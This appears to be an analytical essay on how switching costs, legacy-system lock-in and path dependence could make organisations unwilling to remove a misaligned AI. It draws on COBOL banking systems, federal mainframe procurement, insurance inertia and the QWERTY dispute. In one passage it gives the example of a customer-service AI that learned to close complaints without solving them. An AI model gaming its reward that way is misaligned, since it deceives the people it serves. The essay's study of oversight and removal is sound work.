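# Switching costs and legacy-system lock-in as a model for AI entrenchment

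## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Switching costs are what a user must spend or lose to move from one system to another. When they are large, organisations keep using technology they would not choose today. The usual example is a bank whose payments run on a program from the 1960s. The bank is legally free to switch the program off, and its engineers have the access to do so. But it keeps the program running because it has no replacement, and without one, wages, card purchases and transfers would stop within the day.

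Such programs are common, but exactly how common is uncertain. Baringa's *Legacy Tech Infrastructure Remains a Challenge for Banks* (2025) surveyed 400 leaders of American and British financial institutions. Thirty per cent dated their oldest technology to the 1960s or earlier, 77% said that only one or two employees could work on it, and 67% said that its failure would be catastrophic. Computer Weekly's *UK banks still run software code written more than 60 years ago* describes another Baringa survey, in which 16% of 200 UK banks relied on software from the 1960s. Both sets of figures are managers' answers to a consultancy that advises companies on technology, so they support the claim that many banks run such programs, but not a much more precise estimate.

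Organisations are now building AI systems into similar work, such as judging claims, answering customers and writing the software that everything else runs on. Any of them can cancel the contract or cut the connection, but they may not be willing to after five or ten years of arranging their work around the AI. If going without it becomes harder, as it did with payment software, few people will be prepared to switch it off even though they still can. How fast might that happen, and what about the way an organisation installs AI speeds it up or slows it down?

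### COBOL, and why programs in it last

COBOL, short for Common Business-Oriented Language, is a programming language for business records such as accounts, payrolls and invoices. A committee of computer manufacturers and US government agencies began designing it in 1959, partly to make switching computers cheaper. At the time, each make of computer needed its own programs. A survey that year put the average cost of an installation's programs at $800,000, and the cost of translating them for a new machine at $600,000. With a common language, a company could change its computers and keep its programs. Companies did change their hardware many times over the next sixty years, but their programs accumulated and became hard to replace.

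Legacy systems last partly because they work. An unnamed senior IT professional told Computer Weekly that the old bank systems survived because they properly handled simple transactions in high volume. Legacy systems are also hard to replace because nobody has a full description of what they do. According to *AgentModernize* (2026), a paper on using AI to modernise old software, organisations rarely document their business rules. The rules are in the code's branches, exception handlers and configuration files, added over years of bug fixes and regulatory changes. A programmer who rewrites a billing program from its manual will therefore miss some of the rules that make the bills correct.

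The developers who built these systems, and who could fill the gaps, are retiring, according to *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026), which presents a method for generating realistic COBOL code for research. The paper adds that newcomers struggle to understand the code and find its defects, and that modernising a system that has provided critical services for decades carries substantial risk. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* describes an extreme case, MOCAS, the Pentagon's contract system, which dates from 1958 and has outlasted repeated proposals to modernise it.

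A system's age alone proves little about switching costs. If an old program still does its job cheaply, its owner might well choose it again, so its survival is no evidence that switching costs are high. To show that switching costs keep a system in place, we need evidence that someone wanted to leave it but found those costs too high.

### The vocabulary of staying put

A *switching cost* is everything a user must spend or lose, once, to move from one system to another. A firm that changes its accounting package, for example, pays to transfer its records and loses some weeks of output while its staff learn the new software. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces such costs to investments that a buyer makes in its current seller and would have to repeat for any new one. Switching costs often include *parallel running*, which means operating the old and new systems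 side by side until the new one gives correct results. A payroll office might compare three months of payslips from both systems before relying on the new one.

*Lock-in* is a state in which users stay with a system they would not choose afresh, because leaving would cost more than they would gain. The firm with the accounting package is locked in if a rival product would save it £20,000 but the move would cost £50,000. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a long survey of the economic theory, describes lock-in as "seldom absolute". Writers on AI risk often mean something much stronger. EA Crux Project's wiki page *Lock-in* lists its reversibility as "None by definition", then offers COBOL as a precedent because replacing the old systems would cost more than $80 billion worldwide. That figure is shaky, and even if it were right, somebody could pay it, so it would not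 make the lock-in irreversible. Computer Weekly's banking source says banks are already moving off these systems. The economists' meaning is the one that evidence can test, because costs can be measured and can rise or fall.

*Path dependence* means that a later outcome depends on early and sometimes accidental choices. For example, a hospital might choose a records system because one manager had used it before, and still store everything in that vendor's format twenty years later. *Path Dependence* (Puffert, 2024) lists several sources, including irreversible investments, technical interrelatedness (parts that only work with one another) and the difficulty of getting many people to change together. A path-dependent outcome need not be bad, and economists dispute how often it is.

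A *legacy system* is old software still in use because an organisation depends on it and finds it hard to replace. Böhm, Schoonbaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* that there is no agreed test for whether a system is legacy. Academics tend to stress outdated technology, while practitioners stress how deeply the business relies on the system, and a system with no value to the business usually disappears before anybody calls it legacy. The paper's case is the software that runs gates, container yards and billing for a European port company. Its developers started it in 2006 and wrote it mainly in C#, a modern language, but within twenty years it had become a legacy system, with more than 1,500 web pages, components that no vendor supports and a shrinking number of staff who understand it.

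A system becomes *entrenched* as the cost of replacing or removing it grows. For example, a team might be able to drop a summarising tool in its first month without noticing, but if forty other programs call the tool after two years, it has become entrenched. This does not necessarily mean the team is locked in, because the tool may still be the best one available.

*Coupling* is the degree to which other systems and routines rely on the particular behaviour of one component. *Portable and Secure CI/CD for COBOL* (Askholm, Johnsen and Mauro, 2026) describes an example at Bankdata, a company jointly owned by Danish banks that runs their payment and credit systems in COBOL. Bankdata's programmers tested and released changes through Jenkins, an automation tool. Their scripts, spread over four code repositories, called Jenkins's own functions directly, so even a small change in Jenkins could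 force edits throughout. The team listed every Jenkins function the scripts used, wrote a single package with its own version of each, and sent all the calls through that package. Moving to another tool then meant changing only the package, which the team demonstrated by running the scripts on a rival service, GitHub Actions. The average run also fell from 724 seconds to 130, partly because the team stopped installing software afresh each time.

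This is one case, and two of the paper's three authors work for Bankdata. But it does show that coupling is partly a matter of design, which engineers can change afterwards. The team made the tools around the old system portable but left the system itself in place, and the project's rules forbade any change to the business logic of the COBOL programs.

A *fallback* is the people, skills, documents and older tools that could do the job if the system were gone. A hospital whose nurses still practise with paper charts has a fallback if its records system fails.

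### Replacing a model, replacing a product, removing AI

"Getting off" an AI system can refer to different operations whose costs are largely unrelated. *Replacement* means swapping one system for another that does the same job. The swap may involve only the AI model, or the whole product and the working routines around it. *Removal* means taking AI out of a job altogether, so that people or older software must do it.

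A bank might use AI to screen loan applications. Applicants upload payslips and bank statements, and a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, reads them. A vendor's product built around the model turns the model's answer into a score, passes doubtful cases to a loan officer, and files a record for the regulator.

If the bank wants a different model, the product sends the same documents to that model instead, and the loan officers may never notice the change. Staff run a few thousand past applications through the new model, compare the scores with the old ones, rewrite any instructions that suited only the old model, and perhaps move the cut-off.

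Replacing the product is a bigger job, even if the new vendor uses the same model. The bank has to transfer its case records, rebuild the links to its account systems and the credit bureau, retrain the officers, and satisfy the regulator again that it can explain a refusal.

Removal means that people read the payslips. Suppose the bank employed sixty underwriters before it bought the system and employs six now. It must hire and train fifty-four more, reconstruct rules that nobody has applied by hand for years, and in the meantime make fewer loans or take longer to approve them. After that, it pays the larger wage bill every year. Removal therefore has a one-off cost and a continuing loss, and an estimate that counts only the switching cost will be too low.

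Removal can also be easier than replacement. A bank that kept all sixty underwriters and uses the AI for a second opinion can drop it in an afternoon because the underwriters are a working fallback, while changing products would still involve a tender and a data transfer. An organisation can also get better at replacement while removal grows harder. A translation layer like Bankdata's might let a bank change models every quarter, but it would not keep the bank's underwriters in practice.

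Most writing on AI lock-in deals with replacement. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, distinguishes three levels of dependence: an organisation's software may be bound to a platform, its infrastructure to a provider, or its way of producing software to a particular AI model and the tools around it. She expects the last to grow as companies fit their agent workflows, tests and stores of knowledge to one supplier's AI. Her argument is conceptual and relies on research into cloud computing for its mechanisms. The remedies she proposes, such as open standards and interoperable interfaces, would help a company change AI suppliers but would do much less for one that wanted to stop using AI to write its software. Klemperer's definition has the same limit, because it assumes the buyer can go to a new seller, and in a removal there may be none.

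### Leverage over a misaligned AI

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A mild example is a customer-service agent that was rewarded in training for closing complaints and learned to close them without solving anything. People who worry about misalignment have in mind more capable systems with more at stake. A common reply is that humans can always switch such a system off. Whether that reply holds depends on the difference between *formal leverage*, the legal right and technical ability to switch a system off, and *usable leverage*, the part of formal leverage that decision-makers would exercise, given what they would lose by doing so. A ministry that can end its AI contract at thirty days' notice has full formal leverage. But if ending the contract would stop pension payments, the ministry may have almost no usable leverage except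 in a disaster.

A little notation makes the dependence explicit. Let C be the one-off cost of removal, L the continuing loss afterwards, D the damage the system would do if it stayed and proved harmful, and p the probability that the decision-maker puts on that. A decision-maker who simply weighs expected costs removes the system only if

C + L < p × D.

The *removal threshold* is the point at which the left side exceeds the right, meaning that removing the system costs more than the harm the decision-maker expects to avoid. The same test applies to replacing the system, with the costs of replacement on the left. Suppose the damage would be £100 million and the managers think it 1% likely. Removal would then avoid an expected £1 million of harm, so if it costs £3 million, they will not remove the system unless they come to believe the probability is above 3%. The cost of removal is certain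 and immediate, while evidence of misalignment may stay ambiguous for a long time. As dependence grows, managers therefore need stronger evidence before they act, even if the AI does nothing to resist removal. Replacement would often cost less, but it would not avoid the harm if the substitute came from similar training and had the same fault.

### What a useful model must deliver

The usual COBOL comparison shows that some systems are very hard to replace after sixty years. It is only useful for AI if it also shows how quickly replacement becomes harder. Suppose that on the day a system is installed, removing it would cost a tenth of the harm at stake. If that cost doubles every year, it exceeds the harm after about three years and four months; if it doubles every four years, that takes more than thirteen years. Real costs may grow less smoothly, or stop growing, but a regulator or a cautious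 company should act quite differently in the two cases.

The model must also include the features of an integration that raise the switching cost, because those are what people could change. The candidates so far are coupling, the loss of fallback, undocumented rules and the retirement of experts, but the discussion above does not establish how much each contributes.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the rate and the features. Economists have theories of switching costs, have measured some of them, and have argued for decades over whether history really traps people in bad choices. Auditors have tracked attempts to replace legacy systems. Governments have ordered the removal of working technology, including Huawei's network equipment and, in US agencies, the AI model Claude. These cases provide evidence about the cost and timetable of removal. Studies of people who lose access to AI bear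 on the state of the fallback, while surveys and engineering studies of deployed AI bear on the coupling. AI may also make old software cheaper to replace, which would weaken the COBOL precedent just as people begin to rely on it.

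## What the economics of switching costs predicts and has measured

In economic theory, a user switches only if the gain from switching, discounted to today's money, exceeds the switching cost. Suppose a new system would save a company G dollars a year for T years, the company discounts future money at a yearly rate r, and switching costs S. The company switches if

G/(1 + r) + G/(1 + r)² + … + G/(1 + r)^T > S.

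A saving of $400,000 a year for five years, discounted at 10%, is worth about $1.5 million today, so a company should switch if moving costs $1.4 million. But if it expects to use the new system for only three years, the saving is worth about $1 million and it should keep the old one. The second case may be common with AI, because models go out of date quickly. A new model can offer a large gain, but the buyer may soon face the same decision again.

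The test for removing a misaligned AI, C + L < p × D, has the same form, with avoided harm in place of savings. The left side is harder to determine because a switching cost includes several costs, most of which are never invoiced.

### What goes into the cost

A bank that replaces its loan-screening AI has to pay for moving records, rebuilding links, running the old and new systems in parallel, and retraining. The switch also causes some disruption, as decisions take longer and errors slip through in the first months. The bank also loses complementary investments, which are things it bought or learned that are only useful with the old system, such as a library of test cases in the old vendor's format or the staff's sense of when the old AI tends to be wrong.

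*Technologische Perspektive der digitalen Souveränität* (Stürmer, 2024), a report for the Swiss foreign ministry, distinguishes switching costs that come from the vendor from those that come from using the system well. Vendors create dependence through licences, expertise that only their own staff have, and brands that make a purchase feel safe. An organisation also comes to depend on the system itself as it builds interfaces to it, learns to use it and adapts its procedures to it. Stürmer regards this second dependence as a normal aim of an IT project, because a system that nobody has integrated or learned to use is of little value. If so, rules on licences and data formats can remove only part of the switching cost, and the rest will tend to grow as the system becomes more useful.

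Farrell and Klemperer also distinguish switching costs by how often they arise. A learning cost arises once for each supplier, so someone who has learned both systems can move between them without incurring it again. A transactional cost, such as returning rented equipment, arises at every move. They treat contractual costs, such as losing a loyalty discount, as a separate category because these are a loss to the customer but use up no real resources. A court or regulator could abolish loyalty discounts, but switching would still require retraining.

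Organisations find switching costs hard to estimate. US federal agencies had to estimate them in the 1970s when they bought mainframes, the large central computers of the period. According to Greenstein (1990), *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, officials typically estimated the cost of converting an agency's programs to run on a machine from a rival of its current supplier, and added that cost to the rival's bid. Agencies had reason to avoid asking the rivals for estimates, because the bidder that most underestimates a conversion is the most likely to win it, and the agency then pays to fix what went wrong.

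The agencies also complained that the General Services Administration, which oversaw their purchases, ignored conversion costs when it compared bids. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, found the arguments for counting these costs insufficient. Counting them gives the incumbent an advantage and therefore less reason to bid low. A buyer that ignores them will sometimes pay for a needless conversion, but it may get better prices.

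### Cheap at first, expensive later

Vendors can also foresee switching costs, and they set their prices accordingly. Farrell and Klemperer model this with two identical firms, one customer and two periods, in which the firms cannot commit to future prices. Suppose serving the customer costs either firm $10 million per period, and switching costs the customer $4 million. In the second period, the firm that already has the customer can charge just under $14 million, because moving to a rival that charges $10 million would cost the customer $14 million in total. Both firms know this in advance, so they compete for the customer by cutting the first-period price to $6 million, which is below cost.

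Economists call this pattern "invest then harvest". Farrell and Carl Shapiro analysed it in 1988, and Klemperer collected many examples in 1995, such as banks that give presents to people who open accounts. In the simple model the customer loses nothing overall, since $6 million and $14 million add up to the cost of two periods' service. Small changes to the assumptions break this result. If customers buy more when the price is low, they will buy too much in the first period and too little in the second. If a firm must charge old and new customers the same price, it will compromise between exploiting the old ones and attracting new ones. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them.

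The model implies that a low price for an AI product today is no evidence that the price will be low after customers have integrated it. It also implies that a customer's loyalty is little evidence of how large its switching cost is. In the example, nobody ever switches, whether the cost is $1 million or $40 million, because the incumbent always prices just below the point at which the customer would leave.

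Harvesting also lowers L, the continuing loss from removal, because a customer who pays nearly what the service is worth loses little by giving it up. Such a customer might leave over a modest safety concern. But the vendor could then cut its price, which would raise L and could keep the customer without making the AI any safer.

### How the removal threshold moves

The following example uses invented numbers. A company could replace its AI for $2 million today, but the cost grows by 60% a year as more of its work comes to depend on the system. The managers think there is a 10% chance that keeping the AI will lead to a $200 million loss, so the expected loss is $20 million. The example ignores discounting and assumes that the expected loss stays constant and that the replacement doesn't have the fault that could cause it.

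At first the decision is easy, because the company can spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. After about 4.9 years, the cost of removal reaches $20 million and the company crosses the removal threshold. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | The move pays while its cost is below | Years until it stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 10% chance of loss, cost grows 60% a year | $20m | 4.9 |
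| New evidence raises the chance to 50% | $100m | 8.3 |
| Removal also forfeits $15m of benefits | $5m | about 2 |
| Cost grows 30% a year | $20m | 8.8 |
| Better tools make the cost shrink 20% a year | $20m | never |

If C₀ is today's cost and g is its yearly growth, the time until the threshold is

t = ln[(p × D − L)/C₀] / ln(1 + g).

The probability, the damage and the starting cost are inside a logarithm, so large changes in them have modest effects. Doubling the damage gives the company only another year and a half. The growth rate has more influence because it scales the whole period. Halving it from 60% to 30% adds almost four years, and a negative rate removes the problem. It therefore matters whether AI tools will make migration cheaper.

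The benefits forfeited by removal matter a lot when they are close to the expected loss. At a 10% chance of loss, $15 million of benefits brings the threshold forward by about three years, and with $18 million, removal would no longer pay even today. At a 50% chance, $15 million only moves the threshold from 8.3 years to 8.0.

By the same calculation, the managers should replace the AI today if they think the chance of the loss is above 1%. That threshold rises to 10% after five years and 43% after eight. Shortly before the end of the tenth year, the cost of replacement exceeds the $200 million loss, so replacing the AI would not be worthwhile even if the managers were certain the loss would occur.

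Steady growth for ten years is a strong assumption, though, because the cost can't exceed what the company would spend to rebuild the operation from scratch. If rebuilding cost $15 million, the company in the starting case would never reach the threshold.

Nobody appears to have measured how fast the cost of replacing an AI system grows, although this rate has more influence over the timetable than any other input. Measuring it would mean estimating the replacement cost of the same system in the same organisation several times over some years, and few organisations have an obvious reason to pay for that. The probability and size of a loss from misalignment are also unmeasured, and there is no series of past cases from which to calculate them. Today's replacement cost and the benefits lost by removing a system are easier to study, because a company can price a migration or turn a system off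 for a week.

### Reasons to wait

Besides acting now or never, the managers can wait, which has value when a step is hard to reverse. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that makes an irreversible investment gives up the chance to learn more first. The value of that chance, called the option value, is part of the investment's cost, so a project that would just break even today is usually worth postponing.

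In the invented example, suppose that a test in a year's time will show whether the AI is faulty. Replacing it now costs $2 million. If the managers wait, there is a 90% chance that the AI passes and they spend nothing, and a 10% chance that it fails and they have to replace it for $3.2 million. The expected replacement cost if they wait is therefore $320,000. A faulty AI could cause the loss before the test result arrives, but waiting is still cheaper on average if a faulty AI has less than about an 8% chance of doing so. The managers could therefore be right to wait, even though replacement costs only a tenth of the expected loss.

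The value of waiting depends on the test. If it produces no useful evidence, the managers face the same choice a year later and it costs them $1.2 million more. They may then find the same reasons to wait another year. Delay is therefore dangerous unless someone can say what evidence is coming and when.

Option value also applies to adopting AI. An insurer that dismisses its claims assessors cannot easily get them back, so it should dismiss them only if it expects more than a small saving. Farrell and Klemperer mention a similar loss when a whole market settles on one technology, because users give up the chance that a currently inferior rival will improve and overtake it. A manager who follows the theory consistently would hesitate both to dismantle the fallback and to remove the AI. The hesitation to dismantle the fallback may be weaker in practice, because dismissing staff saves money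 immediately, while removing AI costs money immediately.

### Incumbents' advantage in federal computer purchases

The theory is only useful if switching costs are large enough to change what buyers do. Repeat purchases from the same supplier do not prove that they are. A government office may keep buying Honeywell computers because rewriting its programs would cost too much, or because Honeywell makes the best machine for its work. Its purchase records would look the same either way, but only in the first case is a switching cost keeping it with Honeywell.

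Greenstein addressed this problem using records of mainframe purchases by US federal agencies between 1972 and 1983. His main samples contain 559 and 613 purchases, depending on how he treated machines from two manufacturers that had left the industry. Each purchase was made by an office that previously had computer systems from at most one vendor. He used a multinomial logit, a statistical model, to estimate how each characteristic of an office changed the odds of its choosing each of the five largest suppliers (Burroughs, Control Data, Honeywell, IBM and Sperry-Univac). He controlled for the size and purpose of the new machine and the type of agency, because some offices may have suited some vendors regardless of what they already owned.

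In the simplest version of the model, a vendor that had already sold an office a system had about 5.6 times the odds of winning that office's next purchase, other things being equal. Greenstein accepts that this advantage might still reflect preferences that the controls missed, and writes that the degree of lock-in "can never truly be identified" from such data.

The more persuasive evidence concerns IBM. In surveys of private companies, about 90% of IBM's customers stayed with it, but at federal offices where IBM was the only incumbent, just 56% of purchases went to IBM. Many people blamed politics for the lower federal figure, because Jack Brooks, a congressman on the committee that oversaw computer purchases, had a reputation for obstructing orders from IBM.

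Another explanation Greenstein found is that many agencies still had IBM's 1400 series, which dated from the early 1960s and was not properly compatible with the System/360 and 370 families that replaced it. IBM supplied a program that let a 360 imitate a 1400, but government auditors advised agencies to redesign their systems instead. An office with a 1400 therefore faced a costly conversion even if it stayed with IBM.

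If switching costs explained the incumbents' advantage, IBM should have kept its advantage at offices that already had a 360 or 370 and lost it at offices that had only older IBM machines. The results roughly fit this prediction. IBM's odds of making a sale were about ten times as high at offices with a 360 or 370 as at offices with only older IBM machines. At the offices with only older machines, IBM did about as well as if it had never sold them a system.

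A simple liking for IBM cannot easily explain this pattern, because all of these offices had bought from IBM before. Offices with newer machines may have differed in some other way, for example by having work that especially suited IBM's later models. Even so, this pattern is much better evidence of switching costs than loyalty alone. Greenstein (1993), the version published in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, keeps both findings and suggests that it may contain the first statistical measurement of how incompatibility affects competition.

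Greenstein also found that whether an office had a vendor's system predicted its next choice well, but the amount of money and computing capacity it had invested with that vendor hardly did. He suggests that most switching costs may be one-off set-up costs, such as installing an operating system and training staff. If the same is true of AI, the cost of replacing a system would jump when an organisation adopts it and then stay fairly flat, and the 60% growth in the invented example would be far too high.

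However, I would not put much weight on this for AI, because Greenstein measured hardware. He did not count the programs that relied on each machine or the procedures staff had built around it, and those are what I would expect to accumulate.

### Habit, preference and cost

Farrell and Klemperer describe a study by Matthew Shum that used American households' purchases of breakfast cereal to estimate the cost of switching brands. The average was $3.43, more than the price of any of the boxes. Switching cereals requires no retraining or data migration, so the estimate must mostly reflect taste or habit. A study of Norwegian bank loans, where switching does involve real work, put the cost at about 4% of the loan. Farrell and Klemperer criticize these studies for assuming that customers think only about the present purchase, although the theory is largely about what happens afterwards.

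Health insurance makes it easier to separate habit from preference. *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel 2011) examines the plans that employees of one large firm chose. Three of the plans had the same doctors and covered the same services, so they differed only financially (Econlib 2014). The firm then raised the price of the plan with the low deductible, the amount that patients pay before the insurance starts. For 559 of the employees in that plan, this made it worse than a plan with a higher deductible, no matter how much care they needed. Econlib treats the case as an extreme example of inertia. Preference and the effort of switching both poorly explain why someone would stay in such a plan, since it was worse financially and nobody had to change doctors to leave it.

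Most employees' choices were less clear-cut, because someone who expects large medical bills may have good reason to pay for a generous plan. Handel therefore estimated employees' switching costs, attitudes to risk and expected health together. He then simulated a policy that gave employees better information to reduce their switching costs. The policy helped them as long as plan prices stayed fixed. But once prices adjusted to who was now in each plan, it doubled the losses from adverse selection, in which people who expect high bills gather in the generous plans and drive up their price. Making it easier to switch can therefore leave customers worse off, at least in insurance, where the cost of serving customers depends on who they are.

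When a journal published Handel's paper in 2013, "inertia" had replaced "switching costs" in the title. The change was sensible because his method measures everything that keeps people in a plan, including forgetfulness, after accounting for risk and health.

Abaluck and Gruber (2022), in *When Less is More*, found something similar among school employees in Oregon, who could have saved $600 on average by moving to a cheaper plan. Those who switched were unusually likely to pick a plan listed near their old one on the comparison spreadsheet. A switching cost cannot explain that, because a person who has decided to switch might as well choose the best plan available.

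These distinctions affect what would get an organisation to change AI supplier. A company that stays out of habit may only need a deadline. If it stays because the product is better, there may be no problem to solve, unless the product is unsafe. If it would have to rebuild its operations to leave, a deadline does not make the rebuilding cheaper. Surveys that count how many companies changed AI supplier last year cannot distinguish these cases. A comparison like Greenstein's could, for example by testing whether customers are less likely to stay with a supplier that withdraws a model and offers only an incompatible successor.

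All of these studies are about replacing one computer, loan or plan with another, and none measured what it costs to do without the product entirely. They are also about individual buyers and leave aside increasing returns, often used to explain the QWERTY keyboard, in which each user stays because the others do.

### When buyers stop watching

Switching costs may also affect how safe an AI product is. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, July 2026) presents a mathematical model of this effect. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to a company and decides how open the system is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. The company requires a minimum level of openness, such as a set of documents, before it buys the system, and afterwards decides how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs and there is evidence of it, a regulator can penalise the vendor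 and the company can recover part of its loss.

Lock-in reduces that recovery. Without switching costs, the company can recover a fraction δ of the harm when it has evidence. With a switching cost of s, it recovers only δ/(1 + s), because its threat to leave is less believable. The recovery falls by half when s = 1 and to a tenth when s = 9. Evidence is then less useful to the company, so it monitors less. The vendor faces a smaller risk of a penalty and spends less on reducing harm, although it still provides all the documents the company asked for. Burnat and Davidson call this outcome "proxy compliance".

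In the paper's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With a switching cost of s = 9 it is 37%, and cutting the switching cost to s = 1 lowers it to 27%. Solving the paper's equations for other values gives a chance of about 21% with no switching cost and about 42% with an unlimited one. Lock-in can therefore double the chance of harm in this example, but some risk remains without it because the vendor still controls much of the evidence. Strong independent audits bring the chance to zero at any level of switching cost, because they supply evidence that depends on neither the vendor nor the company.

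Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data. The model has a single vendor and a single round of decisions, everyone knows the underlying risk, and the switching cost is fixed from the outset. It therefore cannot show how discipline over a vendor weakens as an AI system becomes entrenched. Burnat and Davidson also assume, through the formula δ/(1 + s), that lock-in weakens a buyer's position. They derive what follows from this assumption but do not establish that it is true.

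I also doubt the model's assumption that a company monitors only to recover its losses from the vendor. Real companies also monitor so that they can catch errors before they do damage, or stop using the AI for tasks it does badly. A company that cannot leave its vendor has more reason to protect itself in these ways, and might monitor more closely. Burnat and Davidson suggest testing whether companies with deeper integration monitor less, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

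If the prediction is right, the removal threshold is harder to reach than the invented example suggests. The example treats the cost of replacement and the managers' estimate of the danger as independent, but managers who monitor less as the cost rises will also find fewer signs of a fault. After five years, they would need to put the chance of a loss above 10% before acting, and they would have less evidence to raise their estimate that high.

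## Path dependence and the dispute over whether bad choices persist

The best technology for one organisation can depend on what others use. If most hospitals keep their records in one program, colleges teach that program and software firms write add-ons for it. The next hospital then has good reason to buy it, even if it would otherwise have preferred a rival. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more useful to new users as more people adopt it.

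In the 1980s, the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David argued that increasing returns can trap a whole market in an inferior technology. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that there was hardly any good evidence that this happens. If Arthur and David are right, organisations might all keep using an AI that most of them would rather be without, whereas their critics' view implies that somebody will usually find it profitable to help them stop using it.

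### How an early lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the best. The working paper behind it, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, details the model. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice.

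Suppose that each adopter gets 30 points from the technology it prefers and 20 from the other, plus half a point for every earlier adopter of the one it chooses. If n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen A and B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 30 + 0.5 n_A | 20 + 0.5 n_B |
| Adopter who prefers B | 20 + 0.5 n_A | 30 + 0.5 n_B |

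Someone who prefers B will still choose A if

20 + 0.5 n_A > 30 + 0.5 n_B, which means n_A − n_B > 10/0.5 = 20.

When A leads by exactly 20, the two are equally good for people who prefer B, and at 21 even they choose A. Everyone who arrives later also chooses A, so its lead can only grow. B can take the market in the same way if it gets 21 ahead first.

Until one side is 21 ahead, the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. Getting there takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions. If each earlier adopter added a whole point instead of half a point, a lead of 11 would be enough, and the average would fall to 121. The market therefore locks in much faster when users depend more on one another.

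Each adoption of the leading technology also makes it more expensive to leave. When A is 30 adoptions ahead, a subsidy of just over 5 points would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it, but when A is 100 ahead, it would take more than 40. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should support it from the start, because a small subsidy later will achieve nothing.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Adopters can't wait to see which technology wins, and they consider only the users who came before them. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to recover from a bad start. Most importantly, the benefit of extra users never stops growing. If it stopped at 8 points, A would never be worth more than 28 to someone who prefers B. That person gets at least 30 from B, so the two technologies would share the market. If the benefit stopped at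 15 points, A could still take the market, but only if it got far enough ahead while B had fewer than ten users.

Nobody in the model ever abandons a technology, so it has no switching costs that would keep a buyer with its supplier. The model explains why new users keep joining. In a real market both forces could operate at once, and a company that could afford to drop its AI might hesitate because its customers, suppliers and job applicants all use it.

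### The QWERTY keyboard

The typewriter keyboard is the best-known example of a market stuck with a bad choice. On early machines, the metal arms that printed the letters tended to jam. In 1873 Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys so that in most words the arms came up from different directions. The top row of his layout began with QWERTY. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and schools taught it.

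In 1932 August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented an alternative to QWERTY designed for speed. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the faster typing would have repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. David argued that QWERTY survived anyway because typists' skills had to match the machines in offices, training was cheapest on the most common layout, and people who had learned one layout could not cheaply learn another.

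Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing trials and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse. They objected that the two groups of typists in the Navy study were not comparable, and that the Navy measured their progress differently. It compared the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four days with the average of the last four. This makes the QWERTY group's progress look smaller, because if a typist gained one word a minute every day for ten days, the first method would show an improvement of nine words a minute and the second only six.

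Earle Strong ran a later trial for the General Services Administration in the mid-1950s, with proper controls according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an online introduction to the layout. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that the trial found QWERTY at least as efficient as Dvorak. It also reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse the two economists of leaving out relevant facts about Strong, so his trial may also be unreliable. Even if Strong's trial proves nothing, the Navy study is too weak to support David's claim. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call the belief that QWERTY is inefficient a misconception.

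The ten-day figure is also hard to reconcile with the coordination explanation. A large employer that could recover the cost of retraining in ten days could buy the keyboards and train its own typists without waiting for other employers. Either the gain was much smaller than the Navy reported, or something other than a coordination problem kept employers from switching.

### When a persistent mistake is a failure

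A keyboard can be standard because of its history without being worse than its rivals. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence by how much harm results from history and whether anyone could have avoided that harm.

An insurer buying an AI to assess claims can illustrate the three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, two products are equally good and the insurer picks one because a manager saw it at a conference. The choice may last for years, but it does no harm. In the second degree, the insurer picks the product that looks better and later discovers that the other would have served it better. It regrets the choice, but it could not have known, and switching now would cost more than the insurer would gain. In the third degree, somebody knows of a better option whose benefits exceed all its costs, including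 the cost of getting everyone to agree, and the insurer still does not take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree path dependence as a failure, because in the other two degrees nobody could have done better with what they knew and could afford. The standard is demanding but sensible for judging markets, because it would be odd to call a company inefficient for declining to spend £50,000 to save £20,000.

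An AI known to be harmful could fall into either the second or the third degree, depending on what it costs to remove. Suppose the insurer bought it in good faith and later tests show that it is dangerous. If removal costs less than the harm it would prevent and the insurer keeps the AI anyway, that is a third-degree failure. If removal costs more, keeping the AI is second-degree path dependence, which is regrettable but not inefficient. People who worry about entrenchment also worry about second-degree cases, and a proof that third-degree failures never happen would not rule them out.

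The third degree also covers remedies that people neglected in the past. If the insurer knew that keeping twenty experienced claims assessors in case the AI failed would be cheap and worthwhile, dismissing them was a third-degree error. It remains one even if rebuilding the team now costs too much.

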